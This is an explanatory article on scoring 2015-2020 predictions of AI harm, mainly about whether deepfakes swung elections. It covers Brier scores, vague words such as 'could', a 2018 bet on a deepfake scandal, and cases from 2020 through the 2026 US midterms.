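# Scoring the AI Harm Predictions of 2015 to 2020

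## How can a prediction of harm be scored?

Between 2015 and 2020, researchers, government officials and campaigners made many predictions about the damage that artificial intelligence (AI) would soon do. Some expected deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered by AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not, to decide elections. Others expected software and robots to put a large part of the workforce out of work. Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each one, expected them within years. As of December 2026, most of the dates in these predictions have passed, so we can ask which of the harms occurred.

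How a statement can be scored depends a good deal on what kind of statement it is. A harm prediction is a statement that AI will, or probably will, cause a particular kind of damage to people or institutions. A warning is a weaker statement that a harm could happen, without a probability and often without a date. A capability forecast concerns only what an AI system will be able to do by a given time, regardless of how people use it. These are easy to confuse. For example, a forecast that a program will be able to forge a president's face can be retold as a prediction that such a forgery will decide an election.

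### Calibration and the Brier score

A single outcome reveals little about how good a forecaster is. A dry day doesn't show that a weather forecaster who gave a 70% chance of rain was wrong, since three in ten such days should be dry. Over many forecasts, a forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often it rains, so that rain falls on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance, about 20% of the days given a 20% chance, and so on.

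Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, reduced a run of forecasts to one number. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and his complaint about existing scoring systems was that they tempted forecasters into "hedging" and so into forecasting something other than what they expected. He wanted a score under which honesty was the best policy. The version now in use, as Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, explains, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

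Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A forecaster who was certain and right every time scores 0, and one who was certain and wrong every time scores 1.

If five of ten events forecast at 80% happen, each of those five leaves a gap of 0.2 between forecast and outcome, or 0.04 when squared. The other five each leave a gap of 0.8, or 0.64 when squared. The score is the average of the squares, 0.34, and lower is better. Someone who knows nothing about the events can score 0.25 by always saying 50%, because the gap is then always 0.5, so the 80% forecasts did worse than that. If eight of the ten events had happened, the same forecasts would have scored 0.16.

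Squaring the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) removes an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, and lower scores are better. If the score were the plain average gap, a forecaster who said 70% would expect 0.42 (0.7 × 0.3 plus 0.3 × 0.7), while one who said 100% would expect a better score, 0.30. With squared gaps, the first forecaster expects 0.21 and the second still expects 0.30. Statisticians call a score "proper" if forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they believe.

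A forecaster contributes nothing unless they score better than someone who always states the base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened in comparable cases. One of Brier's examples uses ten actual rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2 because he added the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together. That is 0.095 on today's scale, on which a forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21. Brier also grouped a longer series of 85 forecasts by the probability stated. When forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time, so they were making roughly the same mistake as in the worked example.

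Good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Someone who forecast a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Kolassa therefore splits the score into three parts, which measure miscalibration, how far the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones, and how hard the events were to forecast. In the example of the ten forecasts at 80%, miscalibration accounts for 0.09 (the square of the gap between 80% and 50%) of the 0.34, and the difficulty of the events accounts for the other 0.25. The separation part is zero because every forecast was the same.

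Most predictions of AI harm concern a single event, and one outcome is very little evidence of whether a probability was right. Suppose one expert gives a harm an 80% chance, another gives it 50%, and the harm occurs. The first expert gets the better score, 0.04 against 0.25, but gave the event only 1.6 times the probability that the second did, which is weak evidence of better understanding. Ten outcomes are more informative. If ten independent events each had an 80% chance, five or fewer would happen only about 3% of the time, so the forecaster in the worked example was probably overconfident. But harm predictions are seldom made in sets of ten, and they are seldom independent. Forecasts that deepfakes will disrupt five different elections will mostly be right or wrong together, because all five depend on the same software and on similar voter habits.

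Small probabilities are even harder to check. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' probability estimates, 187 people estimated the chance that a politician in a G20 country would blame a major election defeat on a deepfake before 2025 (*Will a politician claim they lost a major election*, 2023). The pooled forecast was 1% and the answer was no, which gives a Brier score of 0.0001. A forecast of 5% would have scored 0.0025. That difference doesn't show which forecast was better. Finding out would take something like a hundred comparable cases, in which we would expect one event if 1% were right and five if 5% were right.

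### Turning "could" into a number

Scoring a prediction this way requires a probability, and most of the predictions of 2015 to 2020 came without one. The Brookings essay *Fighting deepfakes when detection fails* is typical. It says that a deepfake could decide an election but that such cases "are not the most likely scenarios", and it expects instead a slow spread of amateur fakes that will make the digital world harder to trust. It gives no probabilities and no test for when trust has fallen far enough to count. Its claim about elections would be right whether or not a deepfake ever decided one.

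Besides a number, such a statement lacks resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether a prediction came true. A date alone does not supply them. In Defense One's *How Deepfakes Could Disrupt the 2020 US Election* (2019), John Villasenor, a senior fellow at Brookings, expected deepfakes to be "a feature" of that election. A few months earlier, in Undark's *How worried should we be about deepfakes* (2018), Tim Hwang, then director of the Harvard-MIT Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, had bet that they would make no "significant appearance" in it. The two clearly disagreed, but if a handful of deepfakes circulated in 2020 and changed little, both could claim to have been right, because deepfakes can be a feature of an election without being significant in it.

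One might try to supply the missing numbers afterwards from surveys. Psychologists and intelligence analysts have spent decades asking people what probability they attach to common phrases, and for some phrases the results are usable. In the survey figures that *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces, the median reader takes "likely" to mean 70%, "almost certain" 95% and "unlikely" 20%. But answers vary considerably, and "improbable" has a spread of 17.5 points around a median of 10%. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) describes an early survey in which the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent found that 23 intelligence officers assigned different probabilities to the stock phrases in their own reports. It also cites a finding that German accountants assigned markedly lower probabilities than American accountants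 did to the probability phrases in international accounting standards.

"Could" and "possible", the words that matter most for AI warnings, are among the least consistently understood. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) summarizes Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis of 20 studies and 52 expressions, which found broad agreement on most phrases but singled out "possible" as the exception. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) reports a similar problem in Dutch, with interpretations varying most for phrases in the range from 20% to 80%.

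The consequences for scoring are easy to work out. Suppose a campaigner in 2018 called some harm "possible", and a grader in 2026 has to choose a number:

| The grader reads "possible" as | Brier score if the harm came | Brier score if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 42% | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 89% | 0.01 | 0.79 |

The grader's choice alone determines whether the campaigner scores as nearly perfect or worse than a coin toss on the same sentence and the same outcome.

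Averaging more surveys does not solve this problem. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) contains a lookup table that assigns "could be" a probability of 47%. To build the table, the researchers took averages from one older study and midpoints from another (a range of 55% to 85% for "likely" became 70%), rescaled a third study's seven-point scale to run from 0 to 1, and weighted the results partly by each study's prominence. Any of these steps may be reasonable, but the resulting table has some odd features. For example, it assigns 56% to "I'm not certain, but it could be", nine points more than "could be" alone, although the added words express doubt.

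A deeper objection to putting 47% on a warning is that "could" in a warning tells the listener only that nothing rules the harm out. The speaker may privately think the chance is 2%. In contrast, people who use phrases such as "I could be wrong, but I think it's", which is in the same table, are hedging an answer that they still offer as the best one. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* also cites research finding that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. A "could" about prank videos and a "could" about a stolen election would therefore need different numbers, and a grader who already knows the outcomes is badly placed to choose them. For these reasons, the warnings of 2015 to 2020 get no Brier scores here.

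Some people did better at the time, though on other subjects. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus. Open Philanthropy (2023) reported that 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The questions covered scores on standard AI tests, computing power, counts of research papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, but not harms. Test scores and paper counts are published anyway, but someone writing a question about harm has to decide what would count as damage and who would certify it.

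That decision can move the forecast more than any fact about AI does. The Metaculus question about politicians blaming deepfakes drew a forecast of 1%. Traders on a play-money prediction market, where people buy and sell shares in the answer to a question, at one point put 26% on *Will there be a major deepfake scandal*, a question about the 2024 US presidential campaign. To count, a deepfake had to be made to influence the election, reach at least 100,000 voters, and still be believed by many people after it was debunked. People could still disagree about what "many people" meant. The Metaculus terms were less open to dispute, but a politician who blames a deepfake for a loss may have lost for other reasons, and one who did lose because of a deepfake may never find out.

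### The Crootof and Hwang bet

A small wager from June 2018 comes closer to the ideal than almost anything else from the period. Rebecca Crootof, a law scholar, and Tim Hwang bet on whether, by the end of 2018, somebody would make a deepfake of a political candidate that drew more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it. Other researchers joined both sides. The stakes were Manhattan cocktails if the "yes" side won and tropical tiki drinks if the "no" side did, according to an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that survives in excerpt as *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018).

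Deepfakes had then been public for about six months. In December 2017 a person using the name "DeepFakes" had shown how to put celebrities' faces onto performers in pornographic videos, and many amateurs had followed. Academic work was also advancing quickly, and a new system for turning real people into digital puppets was due to be presented in August 2018. Hwang, who had arranged the wager, had long been a doubter, according to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy—Yet* (2024). He granted that the financial interest in using such tools looked obvious, then added, "But one thing in my mind is, why haven't we seen it yet?"

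The bet's terms named a technology, a kind of victim, a scale and a deadline, and the clause about debunking required that the fake have had time to deceive people. No such fake had come to light by the deadline. Hwang wrote that December that deepfakes had made no appearance in the US midterm elections. He had a stake in the bet, but others agreed. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* found no credible evidence that deepfakes had affected the midterms. In March 2019, The Verge's *Deepfake propaganda is not a real problem* noted that Twitter and Facebook had exposed tens of thousands of fake accounts from troll campaigns without finding a single deepfake video. On that evidence, the "no" side had won the bet, which was for tiki drinks.

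The near misses show why it was worth writing down the bet's terms. The closest case The Verge could find was a short-lived anti-Trump video in Belgium. A known political group had openly sponsored it, its makers had used After Effects, an ordinary editing program, and Trump was not a candidate in any election that year. In November 2018, the White House shared a sped-up clip in which the CNN reporter Jim Acosta seemed to assault an intern. The clip was deceptive and political, but it involved no AI; as Hwang remarked, the fast-forward button was enough. If the bet had been about "a fake video scandal in politics", either clip could have started a dispute over who had won.

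The wager's reported terms still don't specify whether views on several platforms add up, or whether a video counts as debunked when the first viewer spots the trick or only when a newspaper prints the correction. Two million views are also only a proxy for harm, since people who watch a video may not believe it, and people who believe it may not change their vote. And a bet at roughly even stakes doesn't reveal the exact probability each side had in mind. Someone who takes such a bet seriously must think their own side more likely than not, but with only cocktails at stake, the bettors may not have believed even that. If the "yes" camp thought the chance was 60%, it scored 0.36, and if the "no" camp thought it was 40%, it scored 0.16. Although the bet settled its question cleanly, scores on one event don't establish who was the better forecaster.

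### Three links

A harm prediction is correct only if three claims are true: AI will be capable of the harmful act, someone will use it that way, and the use will do damage on the stated scale. The first can be true even when the prediction fails, as when the tools for faking a politician existed in 2018 but the predicted scandal did not come.

Imagine a forecaster who thinks about one coming election. (The figures are invented.) The chance that software can produce a convincing fake of a candidate by polling day is 90%. If it can, the chance that someone releases such a fake in the campaign is 60%. If someone does, the chance that the fake changes the result is 10%. Multiplying gives

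0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.054, or 5.4%.

Someone who has just watched an impressive demonstration has evidence about the first link, which is already at 90%, and almost none about the others. Raising the first link to certainty lifts the total from 5.4% to only 6%, whereas doubling the probability of the last link lifts it to 10.8%. A 5.4% chance of a stolen election may still justify a loud warning, but it is a different belief from "deepfakes will steal the election", and a forecaster who gives that estimate should expect that they won't.

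The early skeptics were mostly attacking the second link. Hwang argued that propagandists are pragmatists who want the most disinformation at the lowest cost, and that machine learning, which needs data, computing power and expertise, gave them little that Photoshop or a false caption did not. The Verge reached the same conclusion but argued that the technology was already cheap and easy, and that trolls had every motive to use it but had looked at it and preferred made-up articles. Falling prices, which Hwang conceded were probable, would remove the obstacle if it was expense, but would make little difference if trolls simply had little use for deepfakes.

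The Verge gave a good example of the third link, the false report in 2016 that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump. It spread widely without evidence because people wanted to believe it. A forged video would have added little for believers and would have given skeptics something to disprove. The same article also shows the limits of the scheme, because deepfakes were already harming women whose faces strangers had pasted into pornography. A forecaster who multiplied the three links for elections with perfect accuracy would have learned nothing about that harm, which came from a different use with its own chain.

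The product is valid only if the second and third figures are conditional, each assuming that the earlier links have held. Long chains can also mislead. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to only 35%, so an author who divides a story into enough steps can make almost any harm look unlikely, particularly by leaving out the other routes to it. Scope makes the largest difference. The 5.4% is for one election. Across twenty elections, the chance that a deepfake changes at least one result is about 64%, if the first link is common to all of them and the other two are independent from one election to the next. People who predicted that "a deepfake will swing an election" often left their audience thinking of the much less likely claim that "a deepfake will swing this election".

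### The grades and the sample

Since most of the predictions carry no probabilities, the sections that follow grade outcomes instead. The rule is this reference's own, and it has five grades:

| Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Happened in time | Harm of the predicted kind, on roughly the predicted scale, came by the predicted date |
| Happened late | The same harm came after that date, but by December 2026 |
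| Happened in a smaller or different form | Harm came, but well below the predicted scale, by another route or to other people |
| Did not happen | The date has passed, and no such harm had come by December 2026 |
| Cannot be judged | The wording fits any outcome, the evidence is too thin, or the date is still ahead |

Many sources gave no date more exact than "soon". That word and phrases like "in the next few years" count as five years from publication. Where a source gave no time at all, the deadline is December 2026, which is generous. For a bare warning, the grade describes only what happened to the harm, so "did not happen" beside a "could" does not mean that the person who gave the warning was wrong. The proposition in the Crootof and Hwang bet had not come true by its deadline, and whether it is graded "happened late" or "did not happen" depends on the elections after 2018.

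No rule of this kind removes judgment. Two careful readers can grade an old prediction differently because they disagree about what its author meant. For example, one grader took a 1949 prediction by the novelist Robert Heinlein to be about mass space travel, and another did not. Readers can also disagree about futurists' overall record. Holden Karnofsky thought it seemed fine, in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. The software engineer Dan Luu went through past predictions in detail and judged the record "quite bad", in the words of a forum summary, *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*.

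The score depends heavily on whose predictions are included. Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Heinlein because they had not become famous for being right about the future. Choosing people who had would have made futurists look more accurate than they are. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu describes the same bias in individuals. Poor predictors pick out the few forecasts that came true, or that sound vaguely like something that did, and use them to promote their next ones.

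The predictions included here come from a named person or organization, and they either appeared between 2015 and 2020 or had wide influence in those years. The 2013 estimate that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation meets the second condition, because officials and journalists were still quoting it long afterwards. An ideal sample would be a list drawn up in 2020, before anyone knew the outcomes. The available sample is largely what people remember, and people remember the vivid warnings. Suppose, again with invented figures, that experts made 20 dramatic predictions, of which 10% came true, and 80 dull ones, of which half came true. A reader who knew only the dramatic predictions would think the experts were right 10% of the time, when they were right 42% of the time overall.

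Selective memory also distorts the record in the other direction, because people quote predictions that came true and skeptics whose doubts held up. By 2024, for example, The Daily Beast was calling some of the early dissenters on deepfakes "prescient". People have less reason to look up skeptics who were wrong, and a list of predictions omits harms that no one foresaw. The share of predictions with each grade is therefore not an estimate of how often experts on AI harm are right. The individual cases are better evidence, because we can examine which of the three links held and which failed in each one.

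## Did deepfakes swing elections?

On June 13, 2019, the US House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes. Its chairman, Adam Schiff, told members that deepfakes have "the capacity to disrupt entire campaigns, including that for the Presidency" (*National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"*, 2019). He asked them to imagine a hostile state making a video of a candidate accepting a bribe. He added that social media companies should adopt policies now, "not in 2021, after viral deepfakes have polluted the 2020 elections".

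Most of this is a warning, but the remark about 2021 goes further by naming an election and saying that pollution would follow if the companies did nothing.

Danielle Citron, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, was one of four witnesses. Her spoken statement dealt mainly with people whom deepfakes had already harmed and mentioned "the tipping of an election" only in passing. Journalists later quoted a more direct sentence of hers: "Deepfake videos and audios could undermine the democratic process by tipping an election." Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, lists this sentence among eleven such warnings from politicians, academics and security specialists. Another witness, Clint Watts of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, observed that public discussion focused on foreign adversaries, but he thought the greatest threat might come from domestic groups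 such as political action committees and public relations firms.

Citron had made a stronger claim in *Deep Fakes* (2019), a law review article with Robert Chesney. They wrote that fakes about candidates, if executed and timed well enough, were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later", and that in more cases such fakes would at least cast doubt on the election's legitimacy.

Chesney and Citron's argument depended on timing. They called an election a "decisional chokepoint", a short period in which people make a choice they can't take back. An attacker who releases a fake just before the vote leaves enough time for it to spread but too little for the victim to disprove it. Their example was the 2017 French presidential election, when Russian operatives stole documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, altered some, and published them all. The operation failed, partly because the forgeries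 were dull and easy to trace, and partly because Macron's team had time to expose them. A more careful attacker, they argued, could have released a shocking fake video of Macron as the polls opened. They thought such attackers were held back more by a lack of means than a lack of motive, and that the means would soon be widely available.

### Forecasters who expected little

In late 2019 the security company Nisos published a report on the illicit trade in synthetic media. Meneses quotes its analysts as writing that "we do not anticipate widespread deepfake use in disinformation campaigns in the near term", a forecast that explicitly included the 2020 election. He calls this "a clear minority opinion" and cites a 2020 poll in which 42% of people thought it very or extremely likely that deepfakes would be used to mislead voters that year.

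Tim Hwang, who had arranged the 2018 bet on a deepfake scandal, made the skeptical case at greater length in a July 2020 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Hwang (2020) expected crude deepfakes to become easier to make as the tools became ordinary products, but thought detection software could keep them "largely at bay". He saw custom-made fakes from technically sophisticated groups as the greater threat over time. But even those groups had to find suitable footage of the target, spend time training a model on it, and avoid leaving evidence of who was responsible. Hwang also repeated his earlier point that cruder fakes sometimes work equally well.

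Keir Giles, a Russia specialist at the Conflict Studies Research Centre in Britain, was skeptical because he thought people had heard so much about the threat of deepfakes that no one would be fooled. He called deepfakes the "dog that never barked", according to Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes*, a reply to the skeptics.

Both camps expected deepfake technology to improve. They disagreed about whether people trying to influence an election would choose it and whether voters would respond to it.

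### The US election of 2020

VentureBeat wrote that deepfakes played "a very minor role, little more than a cameo" in the campaign. Most of the few that reached a wide audience were openly presented as fake. The advocacy group RepresentUs made advertisements in which deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un tell Americans that they need no help ruining their democracy. Phil Ehr, a Democratic House candidate in Florida who lost badly, ran an advertisement with a fake version of his opponent and appeared in it himself to explain the trick.

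There was still plenty of disinformation, but its makers used ordinary editing, false captions and plain lies. The research organization RAND later noted that some commentators had been confident that a deepfake would target the 2020 election and perhaps upend it, but that the deepfakes had not come, which matched Nisos's prediction.

Hwang was also right about 2020, but the election barely tested his claim about detection. The winning program in Facebook's public contest for detection software missed more than a third of the deepfakes in the test collection, according to a magazine report that Meneses quotes. If propagandists had used deepfakes heavily, software of that quality would have let many through. Meneses argues that the warnings helped keep malicious deepfakes away, a claim that needs separate treatment. Of the three links, the first had largely held by November 2020, because a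 capable team could make a passable fake of a politician, but the second had failed.

### Slovakia and New Hampshire

The most plausible case of a deepfake swinging an election came three years later. On September 28, 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, an audio recording began to circulate in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist, Monika Tódová. Both immediately said it was fake, but Slovakia's pre-election ban on campaigning made the recording harder to rebut. Šimečka's party came second with 18% of the vote, behind Robert Fico's party, Smer, with 23%, and Fico became prime minister. The timing was almost exactly what Chesney and Citron had described.

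Some commentators called it the first election that a deepfake had decided. They could point to the close final polls, but the exit polls that had put Progressive Slovakia ahead aren't evidence of a late swing to Smer. Pollsters conduct exit polls after people have voted, so anyone the recording had won over to Smer would already have counted as a Smer voter. The exit polls must have been inaccurate for some other reason.

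The size of the gap also weakens the claim. About 148,000 votes separated the parties, out of just under 3 million. If they had been tied before the recording appeared, it would have had to switch about 74,000 people from one party to the other, or 2.5% of everyone who voted, within two days. Many of the people most ready to believe it presumably disliked Šimečka already. Even if his party had come first, it would have needed coalition partners to govern. None of this rules out an effect, and nobody measured how many undecided voters heard the recording before they voted.

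The next famous case came in January 2024, when a robocall in a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire to skip the state's presidential primary. It reached 20,000 residents, according to Washington University in St. Louis's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. A Democratic political consultant had commissioned the call and said he did it to raise the alarm about AI (Michigan Public, 2024). The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate. The incident is weak evidence that hostile propagandists had adopted deepfakes, because the consultant's stated aim was to warn that they might.

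### Seventy-eight cases from 2024

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, studied all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they sorted the cases by whether someone intended to deceive. They then estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor.

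Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases they examined. A California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. Of 22 cases in which candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed intended to improve the material rather than to mislead. Each of the 39 deceptive fakes could have been produced without AI for at most a few hundred dollars. For example, an impersonator could have recorded the Biden robocall. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a News Literacy Project count of misinformation about the 2024 US election, in which fakes made without AI appeared seven times as often as AI-generated ones. In Bangladesh, the ratio was more than 20 to one.

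The database contains only the cases that somebody noticed, so it would miss a fake that worked perfectly. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that entries may be missing, but point out that another list, kept by the German Marshall Fund over a somewhat longer period, had only 133. Their cost estimates are also open to objection, because a few hundred dollars for one video becomes a large sum for a thousand versions of it, and the estimates don't cover the time saved. They answer that the bottleneck is distribution, since making more videos doesn't bring in viewers, and the people who do watch are usually partisans who already agree.

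The cost estimates are relevant to whether AI made things worse, but not to whether a prediction came true. If the Slovak recording changed the election result, Chesney and Citron were right, even if a talented mimic could have made an equally effective one for $200.

Other assessments of 2024 were similar. "It wasn't quite the year of AI elections like many folks foretold," Zeve Sanderson of New York University said in the report carried by Michigan Public. Most visible uses of AI were memes and other content that did not hide its origins, and politicians often shared them openly. Sixteen US states had passed laws on AI in elections or campaigns, according to PolitiFact.

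In July 2024 Elon Musk shared a mock advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, then running for president, and his post drew more than 100 million views within days. The old bet required only 2 million, so its prediction came true, but late. A strict judge could object that the video's maker had labeled the original a parody, although Musk's post did not.

A decisive effect is hard to find in other countries. In Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, used AI-generated cartoons of himself to soften his image. He won the presidency, but by a landslide, and nobody mistook the cartoons for real footage. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election over a covert campaign on TikTok, but no deepfake was central to the case.

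### The US midterms of 2026

By 2026 the obstacles Hwang listed had mostly disappeared, and American campaigns used AI in their advertising far more than in any earlier election. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found 33 AI-generated or AI-enhanced ads by May, with spending of about $20 million. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports at least 164 ads and just under $80 million by early September. Chris Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads* (2026) reports more than 200 ads and more than $137 million by mid-October. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives the total after the election, which was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle. That would put the 2024 figure at about $60,000, which suggests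 that the fakes of that year spread almost entirely without paid promotion.

*Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) cites an October estimate of more than $10 billion for all campaign advertising, so these sums for AI advertisements were less than 2% of the total. But the Wesleyan researchers say their count is too low, because they can identify an AI advertisement only if it carries a disclaimer, if journalists or an advertising tracker have reported it, or if their staff spot and confirm it. The count also includes advertisements that use AI-made imagery but are not deepfakes.

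Many, however, were deepfakes in the full sense. In Texas, the Senate campaign of the Republican Ken Paxton showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, at a desk rewriting the Book of Genesis to make God "nonbinary". The words drew on remarks Talarico had made, some of them altered or taken out of context. A notice about AI appeared after 20 seconds. In New York, an advertisement showed Governor Kathy Hochul strolling with Mayor Zohran Mamdani and reminding him not to say "affordable". The scene was invented, and the advertisement had no disclaimer. By September, 69% of the advertisements in the Wesleyan count, and 78% of the spending, came without one. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in October that more than 70% of the videos had no disclaimer.

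In 2026 the sponsors were candidates and political committees, which most forecasters had not had in mind. About 90% of the advertisements came from the Republican side, and many sponsors felt no need to hide. Schiff's examples had included a foreign state, a lone hacker and a troll farm, and Hwang had thought sophisticated groups would hold back to avoid being identified. Watts came closest to predicting who would be responsible. In 2019 he also recommended that Congress forbid officials and elected representatives to distribute manipulated content, but in 2026 federal law did not even require a disclaimer.

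After the election, NPR concluded that the advertisements had not swayed voters (Javaid 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). Talarico, one of the candidates whom opponents had deepfaked most often, won his race, and Republicans lost heavily across the country. These results rule out an effect large enough to have rescued the party, but not a small one. Talarico might have won by more without the advertisements, since an advertisement can move voters one percentage point toward a party while other factors move them five points away.

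The advertisements may also have had other purposes. Supporters of the Los Angeles mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt shared cartoonish AI videos. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculated that such videos appeal mainly to online influencers who already like the candidate. If so, a campaign can gain followers and donations from them without gaining many votes. In Josephine Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026), Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, said that Paxton would probably have done better to rely on Talarico's actual words, because voters of both parties distrust AI.

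### An experiment on belief

An experiment can isolate how voters react to a deepfake, which election results reveal little about. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger ran two such experiments in the fall of 2020 with the same nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans. They made the deepfakes with the help of industry partners and a professional actor.

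In the first experiment, participants scrolled through a mock Facebook feed with real news about the 2020 Democratic primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or a comic impersonation. Others contained an ordinary attack advertisement or no extra item. Washington University in St. Louis reported that the video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. The video made people like Warren less, but its effect was not significantly larger than that of the audio, the text or the attack advertisement.

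These results count against both camps in the debate of 2019 and 2020. Video wasn't especially persuasive, contrary to what Chesney and Citron had expected, but it did fool more than two people in five, when Giles had expected it to fool nobody. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a more recent study from Utah Valley University, in which people found deepfakes at least as credible as real videos and the deepfakes swayed their opinions just as effectively. That fits with the earlier finding, since a forgery can be as persuasive as other material without being more so.

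The second experiment asked people to pick out the fakes among eight news videos. Sensational fakes were the easiest to spot. While 89% recognized that a clip of Donald Trump announcing his resignation was fake, only 21% spotted the fake in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about a tax plan. If this holds outside the laboratory, the "bombshell" deepfakes that so many forecasters imagined are less likely to fool people than dull ones, which will seldom change a vote.

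The experiment measured belief and feeling shortly after a single exposure, and Warren had already left the race, so it could not measure votes. It also used the video technology of 2020. Better fakes might deceive more people, although the written version, which required no such technology, deceived people just as well as the video.

### What proof would take

Suppose a candidate loses an election by 44,000 votes after a fake reaches 2 million voters. Each person who switches from the loser to the winner widens the gap by two votes, so the fake decided the election if it switched just over 22,000 people, or 1.1% of those who saw it. If it only persuaded the loser's supporters to stay at home, each would widen the gap by only one vote, and it would need just over 44,000 people, or 2.2%. A margin of this size is realistic. Biden's combined lead in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin in 2020 was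 about 43,000 votes, and without those three states he would not have had a majority in the Electoral College.

The 1.1% figure understates the difficulty. If half of the 2 million already opposed the candidate, only the other million had votes to switch, and the required share rises to 2.2%. If 42% of that million believed the fake, as in the experiment with Warren, it would have to change the votes of about 5% of those who believed it. Supporters are also less inclined to believe a scandal about their own candidate, so the required share would be higher still.

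Detecting such an effect is harder than producing it. If 4 million people voted, 22,000 switches would change the gap between the candidates by 1.1 percentage points. Polls taken before and after the fake would each need roughly 64,000 respondents for a change of that size to equal their margin of error, and ordinary polls have about a thousand. Even polls that large would show only that opinion had moved. To attribute the change to the fake, researchers would have to compare people who saw it with similar people who did not. On social media the two groups differ from the start, because a video attacking a candidate mostly reaches people who dislike that candidate.

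The New Hampshire robocall is an exception because it was meant to discourage voting. A fake that does this leaves better evidence than one that changes minds, since American states record who votes but not how they vote. A researcher with those records and the caller's list of telephone numbers could compare turnout among people on the list with turnout among similar people who were not. The comparison would be especially good if the caller had chosen the numbers at random.

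A deepfake could swing a small election by changing only a few votes. In a local race decided by 200 votes, a fake that reached 20,000 voters would need to switch about 100 of them, or 0.5%. The United States holds thousands of such races, and few are studied. A deepfake may well have decided one already without anyone, including its maker, finding out.

### Real footage dismissed as fake

Chesney and Citron also predicted an indirect harm. As the public learned that anyone could forge a video, people caught on camera would escape blame by calling authentic recordings deepfakes. They called this advantage the liar's dividend and noted that successfully educating the public about deepfakes would increase it. Schiff repeated the point at the hearing.

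An early example came in January 2019, when Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video after months out of public view. Soldiers who sincerely believed the video was fake attempted a coup, but it was real, according to a report cited by Meneses. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, described deepfakes from that month as "buggy and flickery". This harm could occur before deepfakes were convincing because it depends on what people believe AI can do, and that belief had spread faster than the software had improved.

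Politicians learned to dismiss real material as AI-generated. In August 2024 Trump claimed that AI had produced a photograph of a large crowd meeting Harris at an airport in Michigan, although many people had filmed the event. By 2026 Nate Persily of Stanford Law School told Josephine Walker that he worried more about the dismissal of real material than about voters being duped.

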